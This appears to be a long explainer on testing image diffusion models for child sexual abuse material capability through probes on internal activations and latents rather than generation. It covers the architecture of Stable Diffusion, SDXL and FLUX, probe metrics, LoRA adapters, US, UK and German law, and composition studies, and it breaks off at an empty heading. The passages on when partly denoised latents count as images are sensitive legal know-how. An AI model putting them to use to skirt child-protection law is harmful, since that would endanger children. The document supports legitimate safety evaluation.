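# Probing the Internal Representations of Diffusion Models for Prohibited-Output Capability

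## Diffusion models, their internal states, and what a probe is

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by predicting the noise and removing it over many steps. Testers usually learn what such a model can draw by prompting it and looking at the output. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026) that in the United States, it is a crime for almost everyone outside law enforcement to test this way for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning visual depictions of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. Testers for CSAM capability therefore look for evidence in the model's internal numbers.

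AIG-CSAM is CSAM made wholly or partly with generative AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that monitors abuse material online, assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images that met the legal definition of CSAM in the first half of 2026. That was 40% more than in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

### From a prompt to a picture

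Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). They observed that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that people barely perceive, and that a generator working on raw pixels wastes computation on it. They therefore trained an autoencoder first. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller array, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. The generator then works only on latents. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image 512 pixels square becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each position, which reduces 786,432 pixel values to 16,384 numbers.

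A separate network, the text encoder, processes the prompt. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words, 77 at most in this model), and the encoder turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder here is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match captions with images. The vector for "eyeglasses" depends on both the word and the words before it, so it already differs from the vector the same word would get after "a table with".

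The picture starts as a latent full of random noise. The denoiser, the network that does most of the work, learned its job on real images: the training procedure added a known amount of noise ε to an image's latent, and adjusted the network so that its prediction came close to that noise. In symbols, training minimizes the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t, c stands for the text vectors and ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction. To generate, the program runs the denoiser on pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats. The number of rounds varies with the model. For FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weight model of October 2026, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives timings at 50 steps for the base version and 16 for a faster one. After the last step the decoder converts the latent into pixels. A run that stops before the decoder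 renders no picture, although a late latent is only one decoder pass away from being one.

Text influences the image through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Each image position supplies a query vector and each token supplies a key and a value, and the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match between one position's query and all the keys into weights that add up to 1. Suppose that a position where the owl's face is forming gives weight 0.6 to "eyeglasses", 0.3 to "owl" and 0.1 to everything else. The layer then adds to that position a blend of value vectors in which "eyeglasses" dominates. Collecting the "eyeglasses" weight from every position gives a grid, the cross-attention map for that token. *Separate-and-Enhance* (2023) describes such grids for Stable Diffusion at 64,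 32, 16 and 8 positions a side, and works with the average of all the maps at 16 by 16.

### Where a state can be read

A tester can stop this process at several places and copy out the numbers.

The text vectors exist before any denoising, so reading them takes almost no compute, but they describe the prompt and come from a network that doesn't generate the image. Cross-attention maps come from inside the denoiser and are spatial, so they are useful for studying which word affects which part of the picture. Activations, the values that a layer computes for a given input, contain more information. A U-Net, the type of denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5, shrinks its grid through a series of layers and then enlarges it. The grid is smallest at the mid-block, where each position summarizes a large part of the picture. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026)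 gives the mid-block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example of a layer to read. The latent can be read at every step, and it changes from a rough, noisy image early on to a nearly finished one at the end. The weights stay the same for every prompt, and a tester can inspect them without running the model.

A diffusion model that samples in 50 steps produces 50 versions of every activation, attention map and latent. A result from "the mid-block" therefore means little unless the tester says which steps it came from or how it was averaged over them.

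These places differ from one model family to another. SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) is a larger U-Net with a second text encoder. FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture also used in language models. Its developers did not publish full technical documentation, so the most detailed public description is *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), which reconstructs the design from the code.

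| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoders | CLIP, 768 numbers per token | Two CLIP-type encoders, 2,048 numbers per token, plus one vector for the whole prompt | T5 for the tokens, CLIP for one vector for the whole prompt |
| Denoiser | U-Net, 860 million parameters | U-Net, 2.6 billion parameters | Transformer, 12 billion parameters |
| Where token vectors meet the image | Cross-attention | Cross-attention | Joint attention |
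| Activations to read | Mid-block, 8 × 8 grid for a 512-pixel image | Mid-block, 32 × 32 grid for a 1,024-pixel image | Output of a chosen block, 3,072 numbers per token |
| Latent | 4 numbers per position | 4 numbers per position | 16 numbers per position |

The change from cross-attention to joint attention matters most for a tester. In a U-Net, the image positions attend to text vectors that stay the same at every layer and every step. FLUX.1 puts text and image tokens into one sequence, where every token can attend to every other. Its early blocks, called double-stream blocks, keep separate weights for text and image, and the two interact only in the attention step, as *DifFRACT* (2026) describes. Later single-stream blocks use the same weights for both. The vector for "eyeglasses" therefore changes from block to block as it takes in information from the partly formed image. A tester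 can still extract the part of the attention table in which image tokens attend to text tokens and treat it as a cross-attention map, but the weights in that part no longer add up to 1 because each image token also attends to other image tokens.

Attention maps also miss some of the prompt's influence in the newer designs. SDXL and FLUX.1 both feed the denoiser a single vector for the whole prompt by a separate route, and attention maps don't show that vector's effect.

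FLUX.1 also differs in predicting a velocity, the direction from noise to image, whereas the older models predict the noise. This matters little for a probe, because the transformer is still a denoiser under another parametrization. Greenberg writes the noisy latent as x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, where x₀ is the noise and x₁ is the image latent. The velocity is v = x₁ − x₀, so x_t − t·v gives back the noise.

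Diffusion model designs keep changing. According to *ImageTTS* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 klein uses a Qwen3 language model as its text encoder and has five double-stream blocks, compared with nineteen in FLUX.1, followed by twenty single-stream blocks. A probe fitted to one model's activations does not carry over to another's. The activation vectors often differ in length, and even when they don't, the same position may not represent the same thing in both models. Even within a single model, the best layer to probe has to be found by experiment. Suriyakumar and colleagues found little earlier guidance on which layers of SDXL or FLUX to read.

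### Linear probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method for language models, where researchers used it to look for properties such as parts of speech. The same method works unchanged on image models because their activations are also lists of numbers.

The most common kind is linear. Write h for the activation, with one number per channel. The probe has a weight vector w of the same length and a constant b, and it computes

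p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the activation has three numbers, and training on pictures with and without eyeglasses produced w = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and b = −1. A run on "an owl wearing eyeglasses" gives h = (0.8, 0.2, 0.9). The score is 1.2 − 0.1 + 1.8 − 1 = 1.9, which the sigmoid turns into 0.87. A run on "an owl on a branch" gives h = (0.1, 0.6, 0.2), a score of −0.75 and an output of 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first run but not the second.

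Real activations are longer and have a value at every grid position. Testers often average over positions for the convenience of a single vector. Averaging discards where things were, which matters when testing whether the eyeglasses are on the owl.

Training means choosing w and b so that p is high on examples labelled "eyeglasses" and low on the rest. A good fit to those examples proves very little, because the mid-block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 1,280 channels, and a linear probe with 1,280 weights can separate almost any 200 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training, called held-out data, and report results only on those. The held-out examples also have to be independent of the training examples, not just separate from them. If every eyeglasses picture in both sets comes from the same studio collection, a probe can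 score well by detecting the studio lighting.

A few scores are enough to compute the basic measures. For example, three held-out runs with eyeglasses might score 0.87, 0.60 and 0.40, and three without might score 0.55, 0.32 and 0.10.

Recall is the share of positives that the probe flags. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three, so recall is 67%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here one in three, or 33%. Both depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.58 lowers the false positive rate to zero without changing recall, while lowering it to 0.35 raises recall to 100% and keeps the false positive rate at 33%.

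AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The six runs form nine pairs of a positive and a negative. The positive scores higher in eight of them (the exception is a positive at 0.40 and a negative at 0.55), so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A high AUROC means the ranking is good, but it does not guarantee that any particular threshold gives an acceptable error rate, so a tester who has to act on a score also needs the other two figures.

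A larger network would often score higher than a simple probe, but it may learn the task itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns. With enough capacity and data, it could learn to recognize eyeglasses from raw visual traces, and its success would then reflect its own training more than the diffusion model's. A linear probe can do little more than weight and add the values already in the model's internal states.

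### LoRA adapters

So far the weights have been those of a base model as its developer released it. Many of the models in circulation are modified versions, and the usual modification is a LoRA adapter, a small file of low-rank weight changes that specializes a base model. The method comes from work on language models. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, *LoRA* (2021) leaves W₀ untouched and learns a change

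ΔW = BA

in which B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The adapted layer uses W₀ + BA. Take a matrix 3,072 numbers square, the width of FLUX.1's layers, and a rank of 16. A full update would hold 9.4 million numbers, while B and A together hold 98,304, about 1% as many.

People share adapters because they are cheap to train, small enough to pass around, and usable by anyone with the same base model. Most teach a drawing style, a character or a product. Developers encourage the practice. Black Forest Labs, for example, released FLUX 3 Image Klein with a base version meant for fine-tuning and tools that supported LoRA training from the first day. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite one sharing platform's report of hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month. They also note that the small, portable format makes adapters easy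 for offenders to exchange, so they developed Gaussian probing, which screens an adapter by examining how the adapted model responds to random noise.

An adapter gives a tester a record of what changed, which a base model does not. However, the entries of B and A are awkward to compare directly. For any invertible r-by-r matrix M, BM and M⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so two files with different contents can change a model in exactly the same way. Anyone can also add BA to W₀ and distribute the merged weights, which leaves no separate file to examine.

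### Decodable, used, renderable

Suppose a probe detects eyeglasses in held-out activations with an AUROC of 0.98. The concept is then decodable, meaning that the activations contain information about it that a weighted sum can extract. The claims that the model uses the concept and that it can draw it each need separate evidence, though people often infer them from decodability alone.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a layer can carry information that nothing downstream uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. In language-model experiments on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise and so did not help with the model's task. The models had encoded it incidentally. To show that a model uses a property, a tester has to intervene. For eyeglasses, the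 tester can remove the activation's component along w, let the run finish, and see whether the owl loses its eyeglasses. This test isn't available for a prohibited concept, because nobody outside law enforcement may finish the run and look at the result.

Rendering a concept takes more than representing it. The denoiser must have learned the shapes and textures that make a recognizable picture, while a text encoder can represent the concept without them. T5, which supplies FLUX.1's token vectors, learned from text alone. A probe on its output might separate "eyeglasses" from "monocle" without error, but this would be no evidence that the denoiser can draw either.

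A linear probe's failure to find a concept also doesn't show that the model can't generate it. The layer may encode the concept non-linearly, or the tester may have read the wrong layer. A gap in the training data doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability either. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on separate images of people with blonde hair and people in eyeglasses, but none showing both, and the models could generate blonde people in eyeglasses. Combining concepts learned only from separate examples is called compositional generalization, and in their experiment it became effective once the training data passed a critical amount.

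Two concepts can each be decodable from a model's internal states without being represented as combined. When a model generates an image from the prompt "an owl beside a pair of eyeglasses", its internal states can score high on both an owl probe and an eyeglasses probe, although the owl is not wearing the eyeglasses. Someone testing for combinations is looking for a joint representation, an internal state that encodes two concepts as belonging to the same depicted subject. Two separate probes cannot establish this, so the tester needs a probe whose negative examples include pictures with both an owl and eyeglasses that the owl is not wearing.

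## What a tester may lawfully run, keep and train on

A probe for a joint representation learns from labelled examples, and for CSAM the obvious positive examples are illegal to hold. The law also limits what a tester may run and what may stay on the disk afterwards. Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, from a mainly US perspective:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
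|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on CSAM | No | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The legal exceptions for developers are narrow. In certain cases, a company may extract embeddings (numerical summaries) from child sexual abuse material that it detected on its own platform and train a detector on them. Any more direct use of the material requires a partnership with the police or with a hotline such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Hotlines may hold the material and give other institutions limited, secure access to it, but they may not test whether a generator can produce more. Only law enforcement may do that, and Kale and colleagues note that police forces may lack the budget or the technical expertise.

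### Training examples

Knowingly possessing CSAM is a federal crime in the United States, and the statute has no exception for research. British law also makes possession an offence, but it gives a defence to anyone who can prove a legitimate reason, which can include research. But in *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the High Court said that courts may treat a claim of research with scepticism, and that the central issue is whether the defendant is a genuine researcher with no alternative to holding the material. A tester who could have used a proxy concept would find it hard to show that they had no alternative.

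In Germany, section 184b of the Criminal Code covers material showing children under 14, and section 184c covers ages 14 to 17. Section 184b exempts possession that serves only state tasks, tasks agreed with a competent state authority, or official or professional duties. It remains unsettled whether a private audit of an image model is a professional duty.

Lawful substitutes have limits too. Ordinary photographs of children fall under privacy laws such as COPPA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe. Adult pornography is a natural source of comparison examples for a probe, but some of it is now illegal to possess in England and Wales. *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (PCB Byrne, 2026) explains that since 6 November 2026 it has been an offence to possess pornography showing sexual activity with someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. A scraped collection can therefore contain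 illegal files even if every performer was an adult. The offence also covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person would take to show real people. A legitimate reason for possession is again a defence.

### Prompts

The image offences cover pictures and data that can be converted into pictures, not text prompts. Running only the text encoder produces text vectors that the image decoder cannot turn into a picture. A text-only reading therefore carries the least legal risk of any reading that starts from a prompt. If the tester then runs the image model, an explicit prompt is strong evidence of what they meant to produce.

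Possessing a collection of prompts could itself create legal risk in Britain. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to items containing advice or guidance about creating child sexual abuse images. A list of prompts known to work might qualify as guidance. In late August 2026, the official text marked the extension as not yet in force. The Act also lets ministers give authorized testers a defence to the manual offence, which suggests that Parliament expected some testers to hold such text.

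Developers mostly avoid directly prompting models for AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AIG-CSAM). Kale and colleagues found that companies report either testing proxy concepts or not running such tests at all. *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, by the child-safety organization Thorn and All Tech Is Human, warns that attempting to generate AIG-CSAM "may implicate local law". It offers "propensity testing" as an option, in which testers check separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can depict children.

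### Denoising steps

Trying to produce an illegal image can be a crime even if no image results. The main US federal statutes on CSAM punish attempts. In England and Wales, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 applies to anyone who intends an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" towards it, even if the offence turns out to be impossible. A tester who asks a model for a prohibited image to see whether one appears may therefore have attempted an offence, even if the model could not produce the image. The German Criminal Code punishes anyone who "undertakes" to obtain such material, and defines undertaking to include an attempt.

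A good motive doesn't remove this problem, because even a tester who hopes the model will fail has to try to make it succeed. A tester who sets up a run to stop after a single pass is in a different position, since they don't intend to produce a picture. Gaussian probing is even further from an attempt because it requests nothing prohibited.

How much an interrupted run has produced depends on the noise level. In training, the noisy latent is a mixture of the clean latent z₀ and noise:

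z_t = a_t·z₀ + b_t·ε

where a_t is close to 0 at the noisiest steps and close to 1 at the end. Putting the denoiser's prediction in place of the true noise and rearranging gives an estimate of the finished latent at any step:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − b_t·ε_θ(z_t, t, c)) / a_t

Even one pass produces an estimate of the picture. At high noise the estimate is poor because the denoiser has little information besides the prompt, and it resembles an average of many pictures that would fit the prompt. For "an owl wearing eyeglasses", it would decode to a smear, perhaps with a darker patch in the middle. Over further steps the estimate gains an outline, then a face and feathers. After the last step the latent contains the whole picture, whether or not anyone decodes it.

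### Latents

The US definition of a "visual depiction", in 18 U.S.C. § 2256(5), includes undeveloped film and electronically stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". Under section 7 of the UK's Protection of Children Act 1978, references to a photograph likewise include the negative and stored data "capable of conversion into a photograph". A matching clause covers pseudo-photographs, which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. Parliament used nearly the same wording in the 2026 Act for court orders to delete intimate images, and none of these provisions mentions latents.

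A fully denoised latent fits the wording closely. One pass through a publicly available decoder turns it into a picture, with no further creative choice. A JPEG file also stores coefficients that software must decode, and nobody would dispute that it is an image. The comparison with undeveloped film supports the same reading. A tester who completes a run but omits the decoder therefore has a weak basis for claiming to have made no image.

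The legal status of half-denoised latents is harder to determine and depends on what counts as conversion. If conversion means only decoding, the status depends on the image the decoder would produce at that step. US law defines wholly synthetic child pornography as an image indistinguishable from one of a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and a pseudo-photograph has to look like a photograph. A blur decoded from the first step meets neither description, but a latent two steps from the end probably could.

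Conversion might instead include the remaining denoising steps. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise, the prompt and the model determine the final picture, so on this reading a file of pure random numbers could be an illegal image if it were stored with the right prompt. This reading would also be hard to apply without covering model files, and the British authorities have not treated the rule as covering them. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, published in May, said that models fine-tuned to produce CSAM were "not currently illegal", although the 1978 Act already covered convertible data. For that reason, the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail. But no statute names a step at which a latent becomes an image, and a prosecutor would be most tempted by the wider reading if a tester had kept everything needed to resume the run.

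German law has no equivalent phrase about conversion. The Criminal Code covers content held in data storage, so it is unclear whether an undecoded latent already depicts anything.

Other saved states carry less risk than latents. A mid-block activation averaged over all positions loses the picture's layout, and the model's decoder cannot turn it into an image. An exception lets some companies keep embeddings of detected CSAM, which is consistent with treating such summaries differently from images, although Kale and colleagues say only that companies "may be allowed" to extract the embeddings. Saving the full activation grid from every step is less clearly safe, because someone could train a network to reconstruct the image from it.

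Deleting a latent after reading it ends possession. It doesn't undo the making of an image, if the law counts the latent as one.

### Decoding

Once a tester decodes the latent, the result is clearly an image. Having software classify and delete it before anyone sees it makes little difference, because the offences of producing or making an image do not require anyone to view it.

In the United States, the constitutional basis for prosecution is less settled when the children depicted don't exist. Mondaq reports that the Supreme Court struck down a ban on certain virtual child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that no child was abused in making it. Congress replaced the ban with a narrower one in the PROTECT Act of 2003, and generative AI has reopened the argument over which virtual material the law can ban. A defendant could raise that argument after being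 charged, but it doesn't give a tester permission to generate anything.

British law does not distinguish between real and invented children. The legitimate-reason defence covers possessing and showing images, but not making them. A separate exception protects someone who proves that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The UK government evidently did not think this was enough for industry, because it told Parliament in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested a model's ability to produce CSAM.

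*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) treats generating realistic abuse images as the main offence under German law, and the person who requests them as the main offender. The exemption for professional duties in section 184b covers possessing material and procuring it for others, but not producing it.

Prohibited images can also appear by accident, for example during tests of lawful adult content. US law gives a defence to a person who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. 18 U.S.C. § 2258A also requires providers of online communication and computing services to report and preserve what they find. Thorn recommends that developers write down their reporting and preservation procedures before testing begins.

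### Suspect models

An adapter built to produce CSAM may itself be illegal, even though it contains no pictures. Section 72 of the 2026 Act makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. Sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A generator is any "thing" made or adapted for use in creating such images, including programs, electronic information and services, so a LoRA adapter can qualify.

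The offence depends on what the thing was made or adapted for, whereas a probe gives evidence about what it can do. The offence does not target a general-purpose model that happens to be able to produce CSAM, and the UK government says the offence will not criminalize AI developers. An adapter's specialization could help prove its purpose. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted in the Mondaq article, points out that many models can produce both lawful and unlawful material, which makes legitimate systems hard to tell from those meant for offending. He expects the distinction to blur further as AI systems develop.

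The Act gives a defence to a person who possessed a generator but neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A tester would find that defence difficult to maintain once a credible probe has flagged the file. Another defence covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety auditor might rely on it but would have to prove that purpose. Hosting platforms are not liable for a user's upload if they did not know what it was and removed it promptly once they did.

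The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only some provisions came into force on 29 June. The image-generator offences were not among them, and in late August the official text still marked them as not in force. It is unclear whether ministers had brought them into force by December.

The European Union is moving in the same direction. According to Mondaq, the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in June 2026 to criminalize designing or adapting AI systems specifically to produce CSAM, as well as acquiring, possessing or distributing such systems. The penalty would be up to two years in prison. The rules revise a 2011 directive, so member states would have to write them into national law after formal adoption.

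Kale and colleagues imply that US law has no comparable federal offence, since they ask legislators to create liability for developing or distributing models built for this purpose. They also warn that researchers who seek out CSAM-trained models to study may face legal risk. If a model has memorized an illegal photograph from its training data and someone can recover it from the weights, a prosecutor could argue that the weights are data capable of conversion into that photograph.

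Mojica-Hanke and colleagues had two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analyse scenarios in which a user generates CSAM, and then resolve their differences. They concluded that the supplier of an ordinary model may be liable in Germany for aiding and abetting, but only if the supplier acted with intent, which includes knowingly accepting the risk. Companies cannot commit crimes under German law, so liability falls on individuals such as an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative.

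Safeguards matter most when a user gains access, which for a downloadable model is the moment of download. Protections that were up to date at publication may therefore be inadequate a year later. A clause in the terms of use forbidding CSAM does not protect the supplier, and a prosecutor could cite it as proof that the supplier foresaw the misuse. If a third party modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever changed it last. Hosting the model abroad does not guarantee protection either, because Germany claims jurisdiction over these offences wherever they occur.

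A positive probe result could become evidence of a supplier's knowledge, especially if the supplier left the model online unchanged. This might discourage suppliers from testing, but under the analysis, missing or outdated safeguards could also be evidence that a supplier accepted the risk. The theory remains untried, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI.

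### Authorized testing

In Britain, organizations outside law enforcement could test directly under sections 111 and 112 of the 2026 Act, which let the Secretary of State make regulations giving authorized testers a defence to listed offences. These include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing a CSA image-generator and possessing a manual. The testing may investigate whether someone built a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can create any. The second purpose would cover an ordinary base model.

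These sections have been in force since 29 June 2026, but they only confer a power to create the defence by regulations. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, and a tester then needs an individual authorization. In its memorandum, the UK government anticipates conditions on testing, fees, and possibly a new offence, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the conditions. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers name AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates for authorization. An authorized British hotline could confirm or refute a probe's result by generating images, which Kale and colleagues' table rules out for hotlines.

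The list in the Act does not include the new offence concerning pornography in which someone pretends to be under 16, so an authorized tester who held such files would have to rely on the ordinary defence of having a legitimate reason. Ministers can amend the list by further regulations.

Kale and colleagues (2026) describe no equivalent safe harbor in the United States. They ask policymakers to create a way for vetted institutions to test models for CSAM capability under secure, limited conditions. They acknowledge that this would need tight governance, because the testing could leak material or harm the people exposed to it.

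## Deciding what capability the probe is meant to show

A tester who is not allowed to generate the prohibited image has to infer whether a model could generate it, and "could" has several meanings. In the example of the owl and the eyeglasses, one model draws each separately but never together. Another puts eyeglasses on an owl when the prompt asks for them, and a third does so even when the prompt mentions only an owl. A fourth succeeds only after a little fine-tuning. Finally, some adapters are trained only on owls in eyeglasses. All of these are capable in some sense, but evidence for one sense may have no bearing on the others.

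In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Thorn and All Tech Is Human proposed classifying models by whether they can produce AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AIG-CSAM). Category 1 models cannot produce it, and Category 2 models can. Category 2a models produce it when a user explicitly prompts for it, 2b models produce it inadvertently, without explicit prompting, and 2c models were optimized specifically to produce it.

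| What the model can do | Category | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Render each component separately | None of its own | Lawful images of each component |
| Combine them on request | 2a | Signs that the model binds both concepts to one subject |
| Combine them when nobody asked | 2b | A rate, measured over many ordinary requests |
| Combine them after cheap fine-tuning | None of its own | Fine-tuning experiments with proxy concepts |
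| Combine them because someone specialized it | 2c | Comparison with the base model, and records of how it was made |

Two rows have no category of their own. A model that can render both components but cannot combine them formally falls in Category 1, as does a model that would need fine-tuning first. If the model that needs fine-tuning is downloadable, it could leave Category 1 as soon as someone fine-tunes it.

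The categories matter because Thorn's advice depends on them. Thorn advises hosting platforms to keep 2a and 2b models offline until someone has added mitigations. If mitigation is impractical, a platform may run the model as a service, where it can filter prompts and nobody can download the weights. It should not host 2c models at all. A test that detects capability without separating 2a from 2c therefore leaves the platform unsure whether to add mitigations or remove the model.

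### Category 1 as a claim about effort

No amount of testing can prove that a model belongs in Category 1. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, point out that a proof would require checking every possible prompt with every possible starting noise. They define security by effort instead. Let r be the chance that one query yields the unwanted image. The chance of at least one success in n independent queries is

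1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

and Q is the smallest n that brings this to 95%. If adapting the model takes time t₁ and each query takes t₂, the developer wants t₁ + t₂·Q to exceed some long period, for which they suggest 20 years as an example.

That standard is very demanding. If a query takes five seconds and the user doesn't adapt the model, twenty years allows about 126 million queries, so r would have to be below roughly 2.4 in 100 million. A tester who looks at a few hundred outputs cannot measure a rate that small, even for a harmless concept. For an open-weight model, t₁ matters more than Q. Creţu and colleagues say a defence should make adaptation about as laborious as training from scratch.

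### The component argument

Thorn's "propensity testing" checks separately for adult sexual content and for depictions of children. It relies on the inference that a model that readily produces both, and is good at compositional generalization, can probably combine them.

In its comments to NIST, Thorn said only that a high propensity on both counts "may indicate" a high propensity for AIG-CSAM. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the finished version of the guidance, keeps the argument but drops the name "propensity testing" and cites "some evidence" for the inference. Neither document gives a threshold for a high propensity or a way to measure strong composition.

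The premise about adult content is fairly easy to check, and the result can contradict what the developer intended. Creţu and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 2 models were trained on data that excluded the images scoring highest for explicit content, but other researchers later showed that the models could still generate such content. A tester should therefore not infer from a description of the training data that a component is missing. "Sexually explicit conduct" is also hard to define, which is one reason Creţu and colleagues chose to study the removal of images of children from training data instead.

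A tester can use ordinary pictures to check the premise about children. But "child" covers everyone under 18, and a model that draws convincing toddlers may draw poor teenagers, or the reverse, so a single yes-or-no answer doesn't show which ages the model can draw well.

The premise about composition is the weakest, because a model may combine some concepts well and others poorly. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) give examples from Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. The model could give a lizard colours that probably never appeared on lizards in its training data. When asked to do the same with a panda, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. A tester who tried only one of these animals would have judged the model's ability to compose as strong or weak depending on which animal they chose.

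The argument also cannot show that a model lacks the capability. A model that fails on one component may have learned from CSAM itself, in which case it would not need to combine components. Kale and colleagues note that investigators have found CSAM in datasets used to train popular models.

### Experiments on composition

To find out when composition works, Okawa and colleagues built a task they could control completely. Each image showed one geometric object with three properties: shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The diffusion model received three binary digits, one for each property, instead of a text prompt. This removed a common source of confusion, since a text-conditioned model can fail at composition merely because its text encoder doesn't separate the concepts.

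One study defined a capability as the ability to change one property to a desired value. A model generalizes compositionally if it can produce a class of object that differs in at least one property from every class in its training data. For objects that vary in size, color and shape, the smallest training set that allows this has four classes, such as large red circles, small red circles, large blue circles and large red triangles. Small blue triangles are at least two changes away from any class in that set.

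Three linear probes, one per property, classified the generated images. Each image's score was the product of the probabilities that the probes assigned to the correct values. During training, the model first memorized its examples, then learned to produce unseen classes one change away from the training classes, and then those two changes away.

The ability to compose seemed to appear suddenly because the success rates for individual properties multiply. A model that gets each of three properties right half the time gets all three right in about 12% of attempts. At 70% per property the figure is 34%, at 90% it is 73%, and at 99% it is 97%. Steady progress on each property produces a late, steep rise in correct combinations. A tester who examines an early or small version of a model could therefore find that it handles each property competently but almost never combines them, and wrongly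 conclude that the combination is out of reach.

When a concept appeared less often in the training data, the model needed considerably more training steps before it could use the concept in new combinations.

Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models, and compare their setup to the use of mice in medical research. Another limit here is that every image contained a single object, so a model could not give one object's colour to another. The experiment tests whether a model can produce the right properties together, but it can't reveal failures in which both concepts appear but belong to different subjects.

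Kale and colleagues' experiment with hair colour and eyeglasses is closer to realistic pictures. They trained models with 295 million parameters on celebrity portraits of 128 × 128 pixels. Each training set had 4,000 images of people with a given hair colour and no eyeglasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 images of people with eyeglasses and some other hair colour. The researchers counted how often the models generated people with both the given hair colour and eyeglasses.

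For blonde hair there was a sharp threshold. With 750 eyeglasses images, about 0.1% of outputs showed a blonde person in eyeglasses, and with 1,000, 1.5% did.

These percentages are much lower than the frequencies of the separate attributes would suggest. In the set with 1,000 eyeglasses images, 80% of the pictures show blonde hair and 20% show eyeglasses. A model that reproduced those frequencies and drew the two attributes independently would combine them in 16% of its outputs, more than ten times the observed rate. The observed rate is probably lower because the models also learned that the two attributes never appear together, which was true of every training image. A tester therefore can't estimate how often a combination will occur by multiplying the rates of its components.

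However, a low rate under ordinary sampling did not mean that the combination was hard to obtain. Kale and colleagues also used a different sampling procedure, this time for black hair and eyeglasses. With 64 eyeglasses images in the training set, the models produced the combination about 9% of the time, and with 250 images, about 27%. The hair colour also changed, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them is very large.

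Kale and colleagues call the first kind of figure propensity, which is how often something happens when the model runs in a fixed, ordinary way. They call the second kind capability, which is what the model can do when someone tries harder. By the formula above, it takes about 3,000 queries to have a 95% chance of success at a rate of 0.1%, and 10 at a rate of 27%. A tester who generated 100 images at the 0.1% rate would have a 90% chance of seeing no combination.

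The distinction between capability and propensity fits the categories quite well. Category 2a concerns capability, and category 2b concerns propensity because the user in 2b isn't trying to get the prohibited image. Thorn's "propensity testing" has a slightly misleading name, since it usually aims to find out what a determined user could obtain.

### Removing one of the components

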